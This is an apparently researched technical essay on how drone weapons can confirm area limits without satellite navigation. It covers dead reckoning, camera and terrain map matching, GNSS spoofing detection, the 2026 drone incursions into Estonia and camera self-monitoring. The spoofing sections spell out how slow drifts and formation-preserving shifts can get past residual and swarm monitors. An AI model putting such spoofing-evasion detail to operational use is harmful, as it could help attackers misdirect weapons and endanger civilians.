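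Dead reckoning software can also underestimate its own position error. It can compute a bound on that error from the known noise of its sensors, which engineers measure by leaving the sensors still on the ground, typically for about six hours according to the test pilots' course. Manufacturers' figures for bias stability, which describe how far a sensor's steady error drifts, usually assume a constant temperature, as Woodman notes. A launch into cold air with the motor vibrating could produce errors larger than the bound. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a proposal for tracking vehicles in road tunnels, calls such a bound only a "candidate" until tests have established how often the true error exceeds it.

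### How long a weapon can confirm an area limit

A weapon can confirm that it is inside its permitted area only while the error bound on its position is smaller than its distance to the boundary. That distance therefore works like an alert limit that changes during the flight.

Suppose the weapon loses satellite navigation while circling 3 km inside the boundary, and its accelerometer error is at most 0.01 metres per second squared. After t seconds, its position error is at most ½ × 0.01 × t² metres, which reaches 3,000 m at 775 seconds, or about 13 minutes. After that, the software can no longer confirm that the weapon is inside the area, though it may still be well inside.

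Position error grows with the square of time, so halving the accelerometer error extends the 13 minutes only to 18. If the boundary is 500 m away, the original sensor's position error reaches that distance in just over five minutes. A constant accelerometer error that matched the average drift of Woodman's unit after one minute would cause 3 km of drift in less than four and a half minutes.

If the 0.01 figure is a value that the sensor stays within 95 percent of the time, and the commander accepts only a 1 in 100,000 risk of a wrong confirmation, the bound must be about 2.25 times as large. The weapon can then confirm its position for less than nine minutes.

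This simplified example assumes a perfect starting position and a single constant error, and it leaves out the gyroscopes. Real systems combine several sensors, such as a barometer, a magnetometer, an airspeed sensor and a camera, and they correct the drift whenever they obtain an independent position. A correction every 30 seconds would hold this accelerometer's contribution to about 4.5 m if each one also corrected the velocity. Whether the weapon can keep confirming that it is within its area limit therefore depends largely on how often it gets these corrections and how reliable they are.

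### Matching camera images to stored maps

Ukraine's Defence Ministry says its longer-range drones compare roads, rivers and terrain with satellite images stored on board, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. An operator flies the drone to a designated area, where the software takes over navigation and targeting. The ministry intends these drones for targets up to 200 km behind the front. The article gives no accuracy figures.

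*SWA-PF* (2025) describes two ways to match the camera image to the map. Template matching compares them pixel by pixel to find where they agree best. Feature matching picks out distinctive points in the image, describes the pattern around each one and looks for the same patterns on the map. Many newer systems use a neural network for the comparison. One of them, *SatFix* (2026), estimates a drone's position and heading from a single slanted photograph, but it needs a satellite image of a region known to contain the drone.

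Terlizzi and Fathian (2026), in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*, tested a method that locates a drone using only the buildings below it. A neural network marks the buildings in pictures from a downward-facing camera, and the software stitches the pictures together. It links neighbouring buildings into triangles, records the triangles' angles and size and the buildings' shapes, and searches a public database of building outlines for the same arrangement. Because the method ignores colour and texture, it does not need a satellite photograph that resembles the drone's view.

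They flew a small commercial drone seven times over the Denver area, at about 100 m above the ground. They counted a result as correct if it was within 100 m of the drone's GPS position. They also ran their own versions of two older methods on the same flights: NetVLAD, which compares the general appearance of images, and BRM, which compares how much of the ground buildings cover.

| Radius of the searched area | Terlizzi and Fathian's method | BRM | NetVLAD |
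|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 7 of 7 flights | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 3 km | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| 6 km | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 9 km | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 12 km | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

In the successful runs at 6 km and above, the final errors ranged from 4 to 41 m. That is much less accurate than good satellite navigation but more than accurate enough to check a boundary 3 km away.

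The table also shows why a weapon should not wait too long before looking for a match. The error bound from dead reckoning determines how much of the map the software has to search. The accelerometer in the example reaches an error of 1 km after seven and a half minutes and 3 km after 13 minutes. The older methods mostly succeeded with a search radius of 1 km and mostly failed with one of 3 km. If the software underestimates its drift, the true position may lie outside the searched area, in which case any match it finds will be wrong.

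With a search radius of 6 km, the new method also needed an average of 49 pictures before its rough position estimate settled. It saved a picture at least every five seconds, so this could take up to four minutes of flight. The computation took about a second on a consumer graphics card, but a cheap drone may carry a slower processor.

All seven flights took place near midday in clear conditions, so the results provide little evidence about performance at night or in fog. One flight followed a snowfall, and the network misclassified patches of snow as buildings. The software found the correct position, lost it and recovered it only later in the flight. Accuracy was also lower where buildings were sparse or evenly spaced, and Terlizzi and Fathian warn that missing or misplaced building outlines in the database make the method less reliable. In a town under shelling, the database may include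 buildings that have been destroyed.

Other camera methods have similar weaknesses. *SASGeo* (2026) lists altitude, season, light, viewing angle and the age of the map among the things that change how a place looks. Ordinary cameras need daylight, and although infrared cameras work at night, the pattern of warm and cool surfaces they record may look quite unlike a daylight map. A drone above cloud can't see the ground at all, and open water has no stable features to match.

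Cloud causes an obvious failure, and the software can continue with dead reckoning. A false match is worse because it replaces a position known to be imprecise with a precise one in the wrong place. Terlizzi and Fathian's software picks the candidate with the best score, which measures how well two patterns of buildings agree. That score does not translate into a distance that the error will rarely exceed, and seven flights are too few to establish one. At 95 percent confidence, seven successes out of seven cannot rule out a failure rate of one in three, and demonstrating a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure.

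*SASGeo* addresses the problem by letting the software reject a match. It would accept a position only if the types of ground cover, the arrangement of objects and the sequence of earlier pictures all supported it. Such a strict rule would prevent some false matches but also reject some correct ones, so the weapon would rely on dead reckoning for longer. So far the evidence for the proposal comes only from synthetic data.

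### Visual odometry, terrain height, magnetism and radio

Visual odometry estimates how far a drone has moved by measuring how the ground shifts between camera frames, so it needs no map. With a single camera, it also needs a height or inertial measurement to determine scale. It fails in darkness, in fog and over water, where the surface moves. It is a form of dead reckoning, and its error tends to grow with the distance flown. If it drifted by 1 percent, the error after 20 km would be 200 m. That can be much better than a low-cost inertial sensor alone, but the error bound must still keep growing without occasional position fixes from another source.

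Terrain matching uses the height of the ground instead of its appearance. A radar or laser altimeter measures the distance to the ground, a barometer gives the height above sea level, and the difference between them is the height of the terrain. As the weapon flies, the software builds a profile of these heights and compares it with an elevation map. With a radar altimeter, this works at night and through cloud. Over water or flat farmland the profile is nearly constant, so there is little to match, and two similar ridges can produce a false match.

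Magnetic navigation works without visible landmarks. Rocks in the Earth's crust make the magnetic field slightly stronger or weaker from place to place, in a pattern that hardly changes over a human lifetime. Nielsen (2023), in *Navigation Algorithms*, describes how software compares successive magnetic readings with a stored map to correct a drifting inertial system. Daniel Clarke, a US Air Force captain, argued in a 2021 thesis that this could work worldwide, including over oceans, where cameras have little to match. The method requires a good magnetic map and a way to remove the weapon's own magnetism from the readings. Removing it is a serious obstacle on a small drone because of its many motors and wires.

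A weapon can also measure its position from radio signals not meant for navigation, such as those of television towers, mobile phone masts and communications satellites. It needs to know where the transmitters are and to receive signals from several of them. Near a front line, an enemy can switch off its own transmitters and jam the rest. RAIM carries over most directly to these signals among the substitutes, since each extra transmitter provides another distance to check against the others. But there is no long record of faults for phone masts used in this way.

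Terrain and magnetic matching software can report an uncertainty along with the position. This uncertainty usually assumes the match is correct, and covers only the noise around it, so it can be small even when the software has matched the wrong place. Until engineers have measured how often false matches occur, the reported uncertainty is only an estimate of accuracy, not a bound on the error.

### What a bound for a camera would require

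Bruvik and colleagues come closer to a real bound. They study an aircraft approaching a runway. A neural network marks the corners of the runway in the camera image, and software computes the aircraft's position and orientation from where the corners appear. Each corner provides two measurements, so four corners give eight. Position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two extra measurements for a RAIM-style test.

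In the simulation, the bound along the direction of flight exceeded 700 m when the aircraft was 2 km from the runway, because a camera looking straight ahead measures distance poorly. The sideways and vertical bounds were much tighter, between 24 and 52 m. When other instruments supplied the orientation, the bound along the direction of flight fell below 140 m. At a distance of 1 km, increasing the number of reference points from four to 30 reduced that bound from more than 400 m to less than 26 m.

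These bounds depend on the assumption that the network misplaces any given point once in 10,000 images, independently of the others. The researchers chose that number because nobody has a fault record for neural networks comparable to the one for satellites, and they leave measuring the real rate to future work. Independence looks especially doubtful on a battlefield, where a single cloud of smoke can hide or distort several landmarks at once. A runway is also an easy case because its corners stay where the surveyors measured them, whereas a weapon has to find landmarks in a landscape that the fighting may have altered.

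Test requirements can leave the same gap. USAF Test Pilot School's *F-47 ANS Performance Validation Project* is a course exercise about an American fighter that combines inertial, satellite, visual, magnetic and radio navigation. Without GPS, the horizontal error must stay within 5 m 95 percent of the time. With inertial sensors alone, the drift must not exceed one nautical mile (1.85 km) per hour. The students also test whether the system detects faults within five seconds, but only with GPS running. An aircraft could therefore meet every requirement without anyone testing its fault detection under jamming, when it would rely on the substitutes for GPS. The exercise does not describe the real aircraft's test programme, but it illustrates how easily testers can treat accuracy as evidence of integrity.

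### Why a time limit lasts longer

Many systems set their clocks by satellite. When the signal is lost, the clock runs on its own oscillator, which engineers call holdover. Its error grows roughly in proportion to elapsed time, while position error grows roughly with the square of elapsed time, so a weapon can check a duration limit for longer than an area limit. The weapon in the example can no longer confirm that it is within its area limit after about 13 minutes. By then, an ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million is off by only about 15 milliseconds.

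Such a clock is still too inaccurate for radio navigation. An uncorrected quartz clock can gain or lose a millionth of a second in a twentieth of a second, and radio waves travel 300 m in a millionth of a second. Receivers therefore have to solve for their clock error along with their position. A duration limit requires far less precision.

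## False satellite signals and the drones that strayed into NATO countries

A weapon switches to dead reckoning or map matching only when its software detects that satellite navigation has failed. Spoofing does not trigger that switch, because the receiver still appears to work normally.

The weapon in the earlier example circles 3 km inside its boundary. After about 13 minutes of jamming, it stops confirming that it is within its area limit. If false signals instead shift its computed position by 2 metres every second, the autopilot steers to keep that position on the planned circle, so the aircraft itself drifts 2 metres a second in the opposite direction. After 25 minutes it can be outside the boundary while the software still reports a position 3 km inside.

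Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, reproduced this effect on a small scale in a flight simulator. The simulated drone moved 5.6 m off its route while its telemetry showed no displacement, and the autopilot's built-in alarm did not go off.

Navigation errors persist after the false signals stop. Most navigation software blends satellite and inertial data, so a false position also corrupts the velocity and sensor corrections that dead reckoning would start from. If the software detects the spoofing after five minutes, its last trustworthy position is five minutes old, and it has to work out when the false signals began before it can identify that position.

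RAIM gives limited protection against spoofing, because a spoofer who imitates all the satellites in view can make their signals agree. Detecting the spoofing therefore requires checking some other property of the signals or comparing the position with another source.

### Signal properties and authentication

Spoofed signals often differ from real ones in strength and direction. A receiver can check for sudden changes in strength, and one with several antennas can measure where each signal comes from and suppress those from suspicious directions. *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez et al., 2026) notes that these methods often need extra hardware and cannot always tell a subtle spoofer from the real satellites. Near a front line, jamming probably changes signal strength so often that an alarm based on strength alone would be little use.

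Authentication lets a receiver verify that a signal is genuine. The European Galileo system has offered this for its navigation messages since July 2025. Each satellite sends its message with a tag calculated using a secret key, and releases the key only afterwards. The receiver stores the tag and checks it once the key arrives. A forger would need the key before its release to produce a valid tag. The tags protect the contents of the message, such as the satellite's orbit, but not the signals' arrival times, which the receiver needs to calculate its position.

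Galileo is introducing a second service that lets receivers authenticate its signals. The satellites transmit short, unpredictable encrypted sequences, which the receiver records and verifies when the key arrives at least ten seconds later. Galan-Figueras and colleagues used the service to authenticate the time at a fixed antenna near Leuven in Belgium, which they believe is the first such result with a civil signal. They could not authenticate a position because that takes four satellites, and only two transmit the sequences so far, with at most one in view at any moment. Even when all Galileo satellites transmit them, a receiver will be able to repeat the check only every 30 seconds, and a drone flying at 180 km/h covers 1.5 km in that time.

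The United States already encrypts the ranging codes of its military GPS signals, which gives authorised receivers similar protection, but a cheap drone usually carries a civil receiver. Authentication also allows a receiver only to reject a false signal, not to recover the genuine one that the spoofer has overpowered.

### Why slow drifts are harder to catch than jumps

The software can check satellite positions against inertial sensors anywhere. It predicts where the weapon should be from its last position estimate and the motion the sensors have measured. The gap between this prediction and the satellite position is called the residual. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the software rejects the satellite position. Otherwise, it moves its estimate part of the way towards the satellite position, because satellite positions normally correct the drift of the inertial sensors.

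Suppose the threshold is 10 m, the receiver reports a position once a second, and the software corrects a tenth of the residual each time. If the reported position suddenly jumps by 300 m, the residual is 300 m and the software rejects it at once. If the reported position drifts away by half a metre per second, the residual grows by 0.5 m at each reading, but the correction removes a tenth of it. The two balance when

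residual = drift per reading ÷ fraction corrected = 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 m

Noise aside, the residual never reaches the threshold. After ten minutes the computed position is about 300 m wrong, and the software has accepted every reading. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) likewise distinguishes abrupt falsification, which is easy to detect, from slow manipulation, which can evade threshold-based monitors.

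A lower threshold would catch slower drifts but also reject more genuine positions, which can easily be several metres out. The software could also stop using satellite positions to correct the inertial estimate, so that false ones no longer influenced it. It would then have to allow for the error that the inertial sensors could build up. With the accelerometer from the earlier example, that error is 1.8 km after ten minutes, so a false shift of 300 m would go unnoticed.

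A better approach is to add up small disagreements over time. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, compare how far a vehicle has moved according to satellite navigation and according to its motion sensors. They measure how far the disagreement exceeds its normal level, call this excess q, and keep a running total:

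new total = the larger of 0 and (ρ × old total + q)

The factor ρ is at most 1, and values below 1 reduce the weight of older evidence. In normal driving, q is usually negative, so the total keeps returning to zero. If q stays at 0.2 for 60 readings and ρ is 1, the total reaches 12, even though no single reading stands out. A neural network then combines the total with the current disagreement and its rate of change.

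On recorded data from road vehicles, this detector scored 0.9932, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen spoofed moment as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. It doesn't measure how long the detector takes to raise an alarm. A car's motion is also easier to measure than a small aircraft's in gusty wind.

The inertial sensors can drift as well. In *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) added a slowly growing error to a simulated drone's inertial sensors. A detector that averaged the gap between predicted and measured motion over a sliding window raised an alert after about 12 seconds, compared with about 40 for an ordinary residual test. The experiment did not involve satellite spoofing, but it supports the idea that averaging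 over time reveals slow changes sooner.

Park and Yoo report the most encouraging result, from a monitor that smooths the residuals of a drone's navigation software. On records of simulated flights, it detected the false drift in all 20 runs at each speed between 2 and 20 cm per second, and in all ten runs at 1 cm per second. At 0.5 cm per second it detected the drift in only one run in ten, but a drift that slow adds up to only 18 m in an hour. If real drones could match this, slow spoofing would hardly affect an area limit measured in kilometres. However, the monitor also raised a false alarm in one of ten flights without spoofing, and simulated sensors do not reproduce all the vibration, temperature changes and wind of a real flight.

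### Comparing the position with networks and cameras

A second source of position can expose a drift, however slow, if its own error does not grow with time. Phones have such a source because they can estimate their position from nearby Wi-Fi and mobile transmitters. In *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) tested this under simulated attacks and then at Jammertest 2024 in Bleik, Norway, where vehicles carried phones through real jamming and spoofing. They compared their method with an older one that also uses network signals. The detection rates below apply when each method wrongly flags 5 to 15 percent of genuine positions.

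| | Simulated attacks | Field test |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed positions detected, new method | 81–96% | 36–54% |
| Spoofed positions detected, older method | 63–87% | 33–57% |
| Median error of the spoofed satellite position | 22 m | 170 m |
| Median error of the recovered position, new method | 1.6 m | 31 m |
| Median error of the recovered position, older method | 4.8 m | 298 m |

Detection was much worse in the field, and the older method's recovered positions were less accurate than the spoofed ones. The village had few transmitters, and the phones typically received a network position only every 3 to 10 seconds. Conditions on a battlefield would probably be worse. Adding data from the phones' motion sensors improved detection in the field by up to 32 percent, but it helped less when the false position moved away slowly.

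The false alarm rate is just as important for a weapon. The phones reported one satellite position per second, so wrongly flagging 5 percent of them means three false alarms a minute. A weapon that broke off its attack at the first alarm would almost never complete one. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, but the weapon would react later. Liu and Papadimitratos did not investigate this.

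Matching camera images to a stored map needs no transmitters, and with the accuracy that Terlizzi and Fathian achieved over Denver, it could expose a false shift of a few hundred metres in the satellite position. But when the two positions disagree, the software still has to determine whether the satellite position is false or the camera matched the wrong group of buildings. Without a tested error bound for the camera, it would need a third source to do this.

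### Swarms that are shifted together

Drones that fly in a group can check one another's satellite positions. They measure by radio how far apart they are and compare this with the distances between those positions. If a single transmitter spoofs the whole group, all the drones compute nearly the same position, so the mismatch is immediately apparent.

The comparison fails if the false signals shift every drone by the same amount. Suppose drone A is at position a, drone B is at position b, and the spoofing adds a shift c to both. The difference between their computed positions is

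(a + c) − (b + c) = a − b

which is the same as before. Other researchers have already demonstrated an approximate version of such a shift on commercial receivers. In Park and Yoo's simulations, an existing test based on distances flagged one attack in 60, or 1.7 percent. Since they had set it to raise false alarms in 5 percent of normal runs, it was no better than guessing.

The group can detect the shift if at least one drone has a position that does not depend on satellites, for example from a camera image of a known landmark. With three such drones that are not in a straight line, the group can also recover its true position. The software first reconstructs the shape of the formation from the measured distances, then fits this shape to the three independent positions to calculate where the other drones are.

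Park and Yoo tested this with eight simulated drones, four of which had an independent reference. In 20 runs, spoofing moved the group about 10.1 m without triggering a built-in alarm on any drone. The method's median error in locating the drones was 0.33 m for the four with a reference and 0.39 m for the four without one. If the drones had recorded at least ten seconds of normal flight beforehand, the method also estimated when a false drift had begun, with an average error of 0.4 to 3.4 seconds. Software needs that start time to determine which earlier positions are still reliable.

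The result is only as good as the references. When a quarter of them were false, the error stayed at 0.31 m in a separate test, but it rose to 2.27 m when half were. References can also drift. Park and Yoo derive the slowest false drift that their detector can catch:

slowest detectable drift = 2γ ÷ (1 − s/T) + noise

Here γ is the speed at which the reference may drift, s is the time at which the spoofing starts and T is the length of the flight. In the simulations, the noise term was about 1.3 cm per second. If the reference drifts by 1 cm per second and the spoofing starts a quarter of the way through the flight, the limit is about 4 cm per second. Over the remaining 60 seconds of one of the standard runs, that allows an undetected shift of 2.4 m, which is too small to matter for most area limits. Obtaining a reference at all is harder. The simulated camera was accurate to about 6 cm,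 but only within about 4 m of the centre of its landmarks, and an attacker has no surveyed landmarks to use behind enemy lines.

A group without any absolute reference can still detect some of these attacks. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, use the fact that spoofing transmitters are much closer than satellites. A signal from 20,000 km away reaches a swarm 90 m wide as a practically flat wave. A signal from 5 km away arrives as a curved one, so it has to travel slightly further to a drone at the edge, 45 m from the centre:

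extra distance = 45² ÷ (2 × 5,000) ≈ 0.2 m

The spoofer can delay the signal, but this doesn't change the curve because the delay is the same for every drone. In simulations with 16 drones flying straight, the test detected transmitters 5 km away in 13 to 60 percent of ten-second periods, depending on the satellites' positions in the sky. An earlier test detected them in at most 5 percent. When the swarm turned and its receivers measured the signals' frequency very precisely, the new test detected them in every period.

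The researchers allowed one false alarm in 512 periods, or about one every 85 minutes, which is rare enough to make repeated testing useful. Even with a 13 percent chance of an alarm in each period, the chance of at least one would be 57 percent after a minute and 98 percent after five, as long as the errors in successive periods were independent. Real receiver errors often persist for a while, so the chance would rise more slowly.

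The test can detect that the transmitters are too close to be satellites, but it cannot measure how far they have shifted the swarm. An alarm therefore leaves the weapon with no satellite position instead of a false one. This is an improvement because the software stops confirming that the weapon is within an area limit it may have broken. The weapon then has to rely on dead reckoning from its last trusted position.

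### The incursions of 2026

These studies took place in simulators and on roads. In 2026, Ukrainian long-range drones flew through real jamming and spoofing on their way to attack the oil ports of Ust-Luga and Primorsk on Russia's Baltic coast. The ports are around 30 km from the Estonian and Finnish borders, according to ERR News' *Air threat alert*, and several of the drones strayed into Baltic and Finnish airspace.

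On 25 March, a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in north-eastern Estonia. Six days later, Estonia recorded about ten drones in one night, as Zaikova reported in *Estonia believes that the drones that fell on its territory at night*. Neither Fakti.bg's *Air alert! Ukrainian drones have entered Estonia and Finland again* (1 April 2026) nor ERR News gives a number for Finland, so Finland's share of the incidents is unclear.

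At noon on 19 May, a drone entered south-eastern Estonia from Russia. Romanian F-16s based in Lithuania, which were on a training flight, identified it by sight and destroyed it with one missile, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026). This was the first time a NATO fighter had shot down a drone over Estonia. The next day, after a drone appeared near the Belarusian border, Lithuania declared its first red-level air alert and told people in Vilnius to take shelter. In June, French jets shot down a drone over Latvia, according to Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days*.

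Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted 12 incidents in Latvia, seven in Lithuania and five in Estonia between the start of 2025 and 21 May 2026. At least 15 of the 24 happened in 2026. The tally is of incidents rather than aircraft, so a night with ten drones may count as one incident.

Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, has since said that 39 Ukrainian drones entered Estonian airspace on 12 days in 2026 and that six came down in the country, figures that news outlets were reporting by 2 December. The Estonian public broadcaster's article, ERR's *Ukraina droonid on sisenenud Eesti õhuruumi kokku 39 drooniga*, gives the total of six but lists only five: one at Auvere, two on 31 March, the one shot down on 19 May, and wreckage found near Aakre on 24 August. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*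 (2026) repeats the list of five. The broadcaster's English version, ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026), also includes a drone found in Rõuge municipality on 3 June, which brings the list to six.

The Aakre case is still doubtful. Baltic News' *Estonia to learn drone defense from Ukraine after airspace breach*, which was online by June 2026, describes a drone that exploded on 24 August near the village of Koruste, in the same municipality as Aakre. That explosion therefore happened in 2025 or earlier. Either two drones turned up in the municipality on the same date in different years, or the list for 2026 includes an older case, in which case only five drones fell in 2026.

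The total of 39 is probably too low. Herem said Estonian radars detect aircraft below 100 metres only intermittently. On 3 June, the date he gives for the Rõuge drone, the armed forces reported detecting no drones in Estonian airspace.

He also compared the 39 drones that entered Estonia with the "thousands" that had attacked targets in nearby parts of Russia over the same period. The share that entered Estonia would be about 2 percent if there were 2,000 drones, or 0.8 percent if there were 5,000. Most of the 39 stayed only for minutes.

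These percentages do not measure how often navigation failed. The 39 exclude drones that strayed into Latvia, fell into the Gulf of Finland or missed their targets inside Russia. Russian air defences also destroyed many drones before they could stray. Herem put the success rate of such defences at up to 80 percent against drones with petrol engines. If they destroyed 80 percent of 2,000 drones before any reached the border, the 39 would be almost 10 percent of the remaining 400.

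### Why the drones strayed

*What to make of Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace* (Gayle and Schultz, 2026) reports that Ukraine accused Russia of taking control of the drone shot down on 19 May, and others, and redirecting them towards NATO members. This is technically possible, since researchers have diverted a drone with false satellite signals in field tests. Russia would also have a motive, because every drone that falls on an ally embarrasses Ukraine. But Ukraine also has an interest in blaming Russia, and does not appear to have published flight records that would support the accusation.

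Estonian officers have described the diversions as a by-product of Russia's efforts to keep drones from hitting the ports. After the night of 31 March, Colonel Uku Arold of the Estonian Defence Forces said that Russia used various means to knock drones off course and that this was "most likely" what had happened (Reform.news, *Drones Entered Estonian Airspace Overnight*). The Defence Forces also reported heavy Russian spoofing and jamming during the incident on 19 May.

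Herem was more cautious in December. He said the cause could be human or technical error in a drone's settings, or the electronic or kinetic effects of Russian air defence. Missile fragments can damage a drone and send it off its route. He added that nobody could explain the case of 11 November, when a drone crossed Lithuania and Latvia before it entered Estonia near Krabi.

Moscow instead accuses Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania of opening their airspace to Ukrainian attacks, according to Shorouk News' *39 مسيرة أوكرانية تخترق المجال الجوي لإستونيا هذا العام*. Hanno Pevkur, Herem's predecessor, said in May that Estonia had given no such permission and that Ukraine had not asked for it. Herem said the surviving wreckage could not disprove Ukraine's claim that it plans no routes through Estonia. He argued more convincingly that if Ukraine had been free to use Estonian airspace to avoid Russian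 air defences, far more than 39 of several thousand drones would probably have flown through it.

The by-product explanation fits most of the evidence. The ports are so close to the border that a drone can cross it without being steered there. After 1,000 km of dead reckoning, a heading error of less than two degrees puts a drone 30 km off course, and one that overshoots its target at 150 km/h covers the same distance in 12 minutes. Hallam (2026), in *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia*, linked the growing number of strays to Ukraine's more frequent and more intense attacks on the Baltic oil facilities. Every explanation except permission would predict this increase, though, because more launches also mean more technical faults.

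Random faults are unlikely to be the main reason ten drones strayed on 31 March. If each drone failed independently about 1 percent of the time, ten strays in one night would require a raid of about 1,000. A shared cause is more likely, such as interference across the whole approach or a planning error in a route that several drones used. The number of strays doesn't distinguish interference from bad planning, or jamming from spoofing.

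The strike on the Auvere chimney is weak evidence either way about whether somebody aimed the drone. It is only one case, and a tall chimney is one of the first things that a drone flying below 100 metres is likely to hit by accident.

### What flight data could show

A recording of each flight could distinguish most of these causes. Jamming would show up as a loss of satellite navigation, followed by a growing error in dead reckoning. Spoofing would leave an apparently valid satellite position that diverged, gradually or suddenly, from the inertial track. After a planning error, the satellite and inertial positions would agree, and the drone would have followed its stored route. Missile damage might appear as a sudden jolt and a loss of control. Even a complete record of spoofing would not show whether the Russian operators meant to send the drone into Estonia or only away from the port.

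No such recordings seem to be public. Estonia's Internal Security Service opened a criminal investigation into the 19 May incident and may know more than it has released. Herem referred only to the surviving parts of the drones, not to any flight data.

The reports also do not indicate that any of the drones carried an area check with the Estonian border stored on board, though some may have. The 39 entries could have come from drones that had no check, drones whose check passed because the position was false, or drones whose check detected the problem but could not make them turn around. Each case would need a different remedy. A drone without a check needs a stored border, but a stored border would not help a drone that computes a false position.

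The count of incursions excludes any drone that a working check kept out of Estonia. On 1 September, a drone flew towards the Estonian border city of Narva but changed course before reaching Estonian airspace, according to Kyiv Independent's *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*. It may have followed a planned turn, responded to interference or detected the border, and radar tracks alone cannot show which of these happened.

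## Judging whether the camera and target recognition still work

A weapon that has lost both its control link and satellite navigation depends on its camera for almost everything. In October 2026, the radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov, now an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Russian Molniya, V2U and Lancet drones use artificial intelligence to navigate by the look of the terrain and to find targets (Novyny.LIVE's *Российские дроны с ИИ самостоятельно находят цели*). He gave the example of a drone that finds a railway line, follows it until it detects a train, and attacks the locomotive. On such a drone, a dirty lens can make both the area check and the target check unreliable.

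A camera can mislead the software in three ways. The sensor may be faulty or blinded, for example because the lens is cracked or the sun is shining into it. The picture may be clear but unlike the software's training pictures, such as a snow-covered town when the software was trained on summer fields. Or the picture may be clear and familiar but show a decoy. A runtime monitor, the software that runs the self-check in flight, can usually detect a blinded sensor and sometimes an unfamiliar picture, but it can rarely detect a good decoy from the picture alone.

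### Self-tests and image quality

A camera self-test needs no knowledge of the scene. The software checks that frames arrive at the expected rate and that successive frames differ slightly. A working sensor always produces some noise, so a run of identical frames means the picture has frozen. The software can also count the pixels stuck at black or full white. These tests catch a broken cable or a camera pointing into the sun, but not a thin film of oil that slightly blurs the picture.

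Image-quality checks can catch some of these subtler faults. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, calculate four numbers for each picture. Brightness is the average pixel value. Saturation measures how strong the colours are, which haze reduces. The edge measure is the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply. Entropy stands in for contrast:

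entropy = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of pixels with brightness level i, and the sum runs over 256 levels. Entropy is 0 if all pixels have the same brightness and 8 if every level is equally common. In a low-contrast picture, the pixels are concentrated in a few levels, so entropy is lower.

Recognition can suffer very differently in two pictures with the same measurements, such as contrast. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a preprint by two authors at a high school, tested three person detectors on aerial photographs with artificial smoke, dust, rain and darkness added. At the heaviest setting, smoke and dust reduced contrast to almost the same value. In one of the two image collections, one detector still found 39 percent of the people through the smoke but only 6 percent through the dust. A contrast limit strict enough to reject the dusty pictures would also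 reject the smoky ones.

### The flight tests at the German Aerospace Center

Torens and his colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built their monitor for air taxis. An air taxi must not land while people are standing on the pad, so a neural network looks for them in pictures from a downward-facing camera. One part of the monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the limits set for the network: a height of 20 to 50 m above the ground, a speed of up to 10 m/s, a camera tilt of up to 10 degrees and a position inside set zones on the airfield. A separate part checks the four image properties. The software treats the network's detections as trustworthy only if both checks pass.

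In October 2022, the team flew a six-rotor drone twelve times over an airfield near Cochstedt, using mannequins in place of people. On some flights, the team deliberately broke the limits, for example by flying at a height of 80 m, at 15 m/s or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The camera took 6,993 pictures. The team picked 587 at random and marked the 684 objects in them by hand.

Across these pictures, 74 percent of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51 percent of the mannequins. In the pictures taken within the limits, the figures were 96 and 87 percent. The envelope was therefore worth checking, even though the engineers had set it partly by judgement. But most of the flights outside it were far outside, so the results provide little evidence about performance just beyond a limit, such as at 55 m. Even within the limits, the network missed about one mannequin in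 eight, so a monitor of this kind can confirm that conditions are suitable but not that the network has found everyone.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge measure never rose above 0.01, whereas in the comparison flights it never fell below 0.1, so a threshold between those values would have separated the two groups. The result is encouraging, but it covers one kind of fault over one airfield in good daylight. Fresh snow and calm water also have few edges, so they might cause a false alarm when the lens is clean. Torens and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate.

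The monitor also needs satellite navigation. It checks the position from satellite navigation against the zones, and calculates height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a stored map from the satellite navigation altitude. Under jamming, a weapon with this design would lose both checks or need substitutes for them. The camera angle check would be affected least, because inertial sensors can measure the angle.

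In DLR's concept, a human pilot always sees the picture and takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. An attacking drone without a control link has no pilot who can do this.

### Why confidence scores mislead

Recognition software attaches a confidence score to its results, and a low score looks like a natural alarm. A typical classifier computes a raw score z for every class it knows, then converts the scores so that they add up to 1:

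confidence in class k = e^z(k) ÷ (sum of e^z over all classes)

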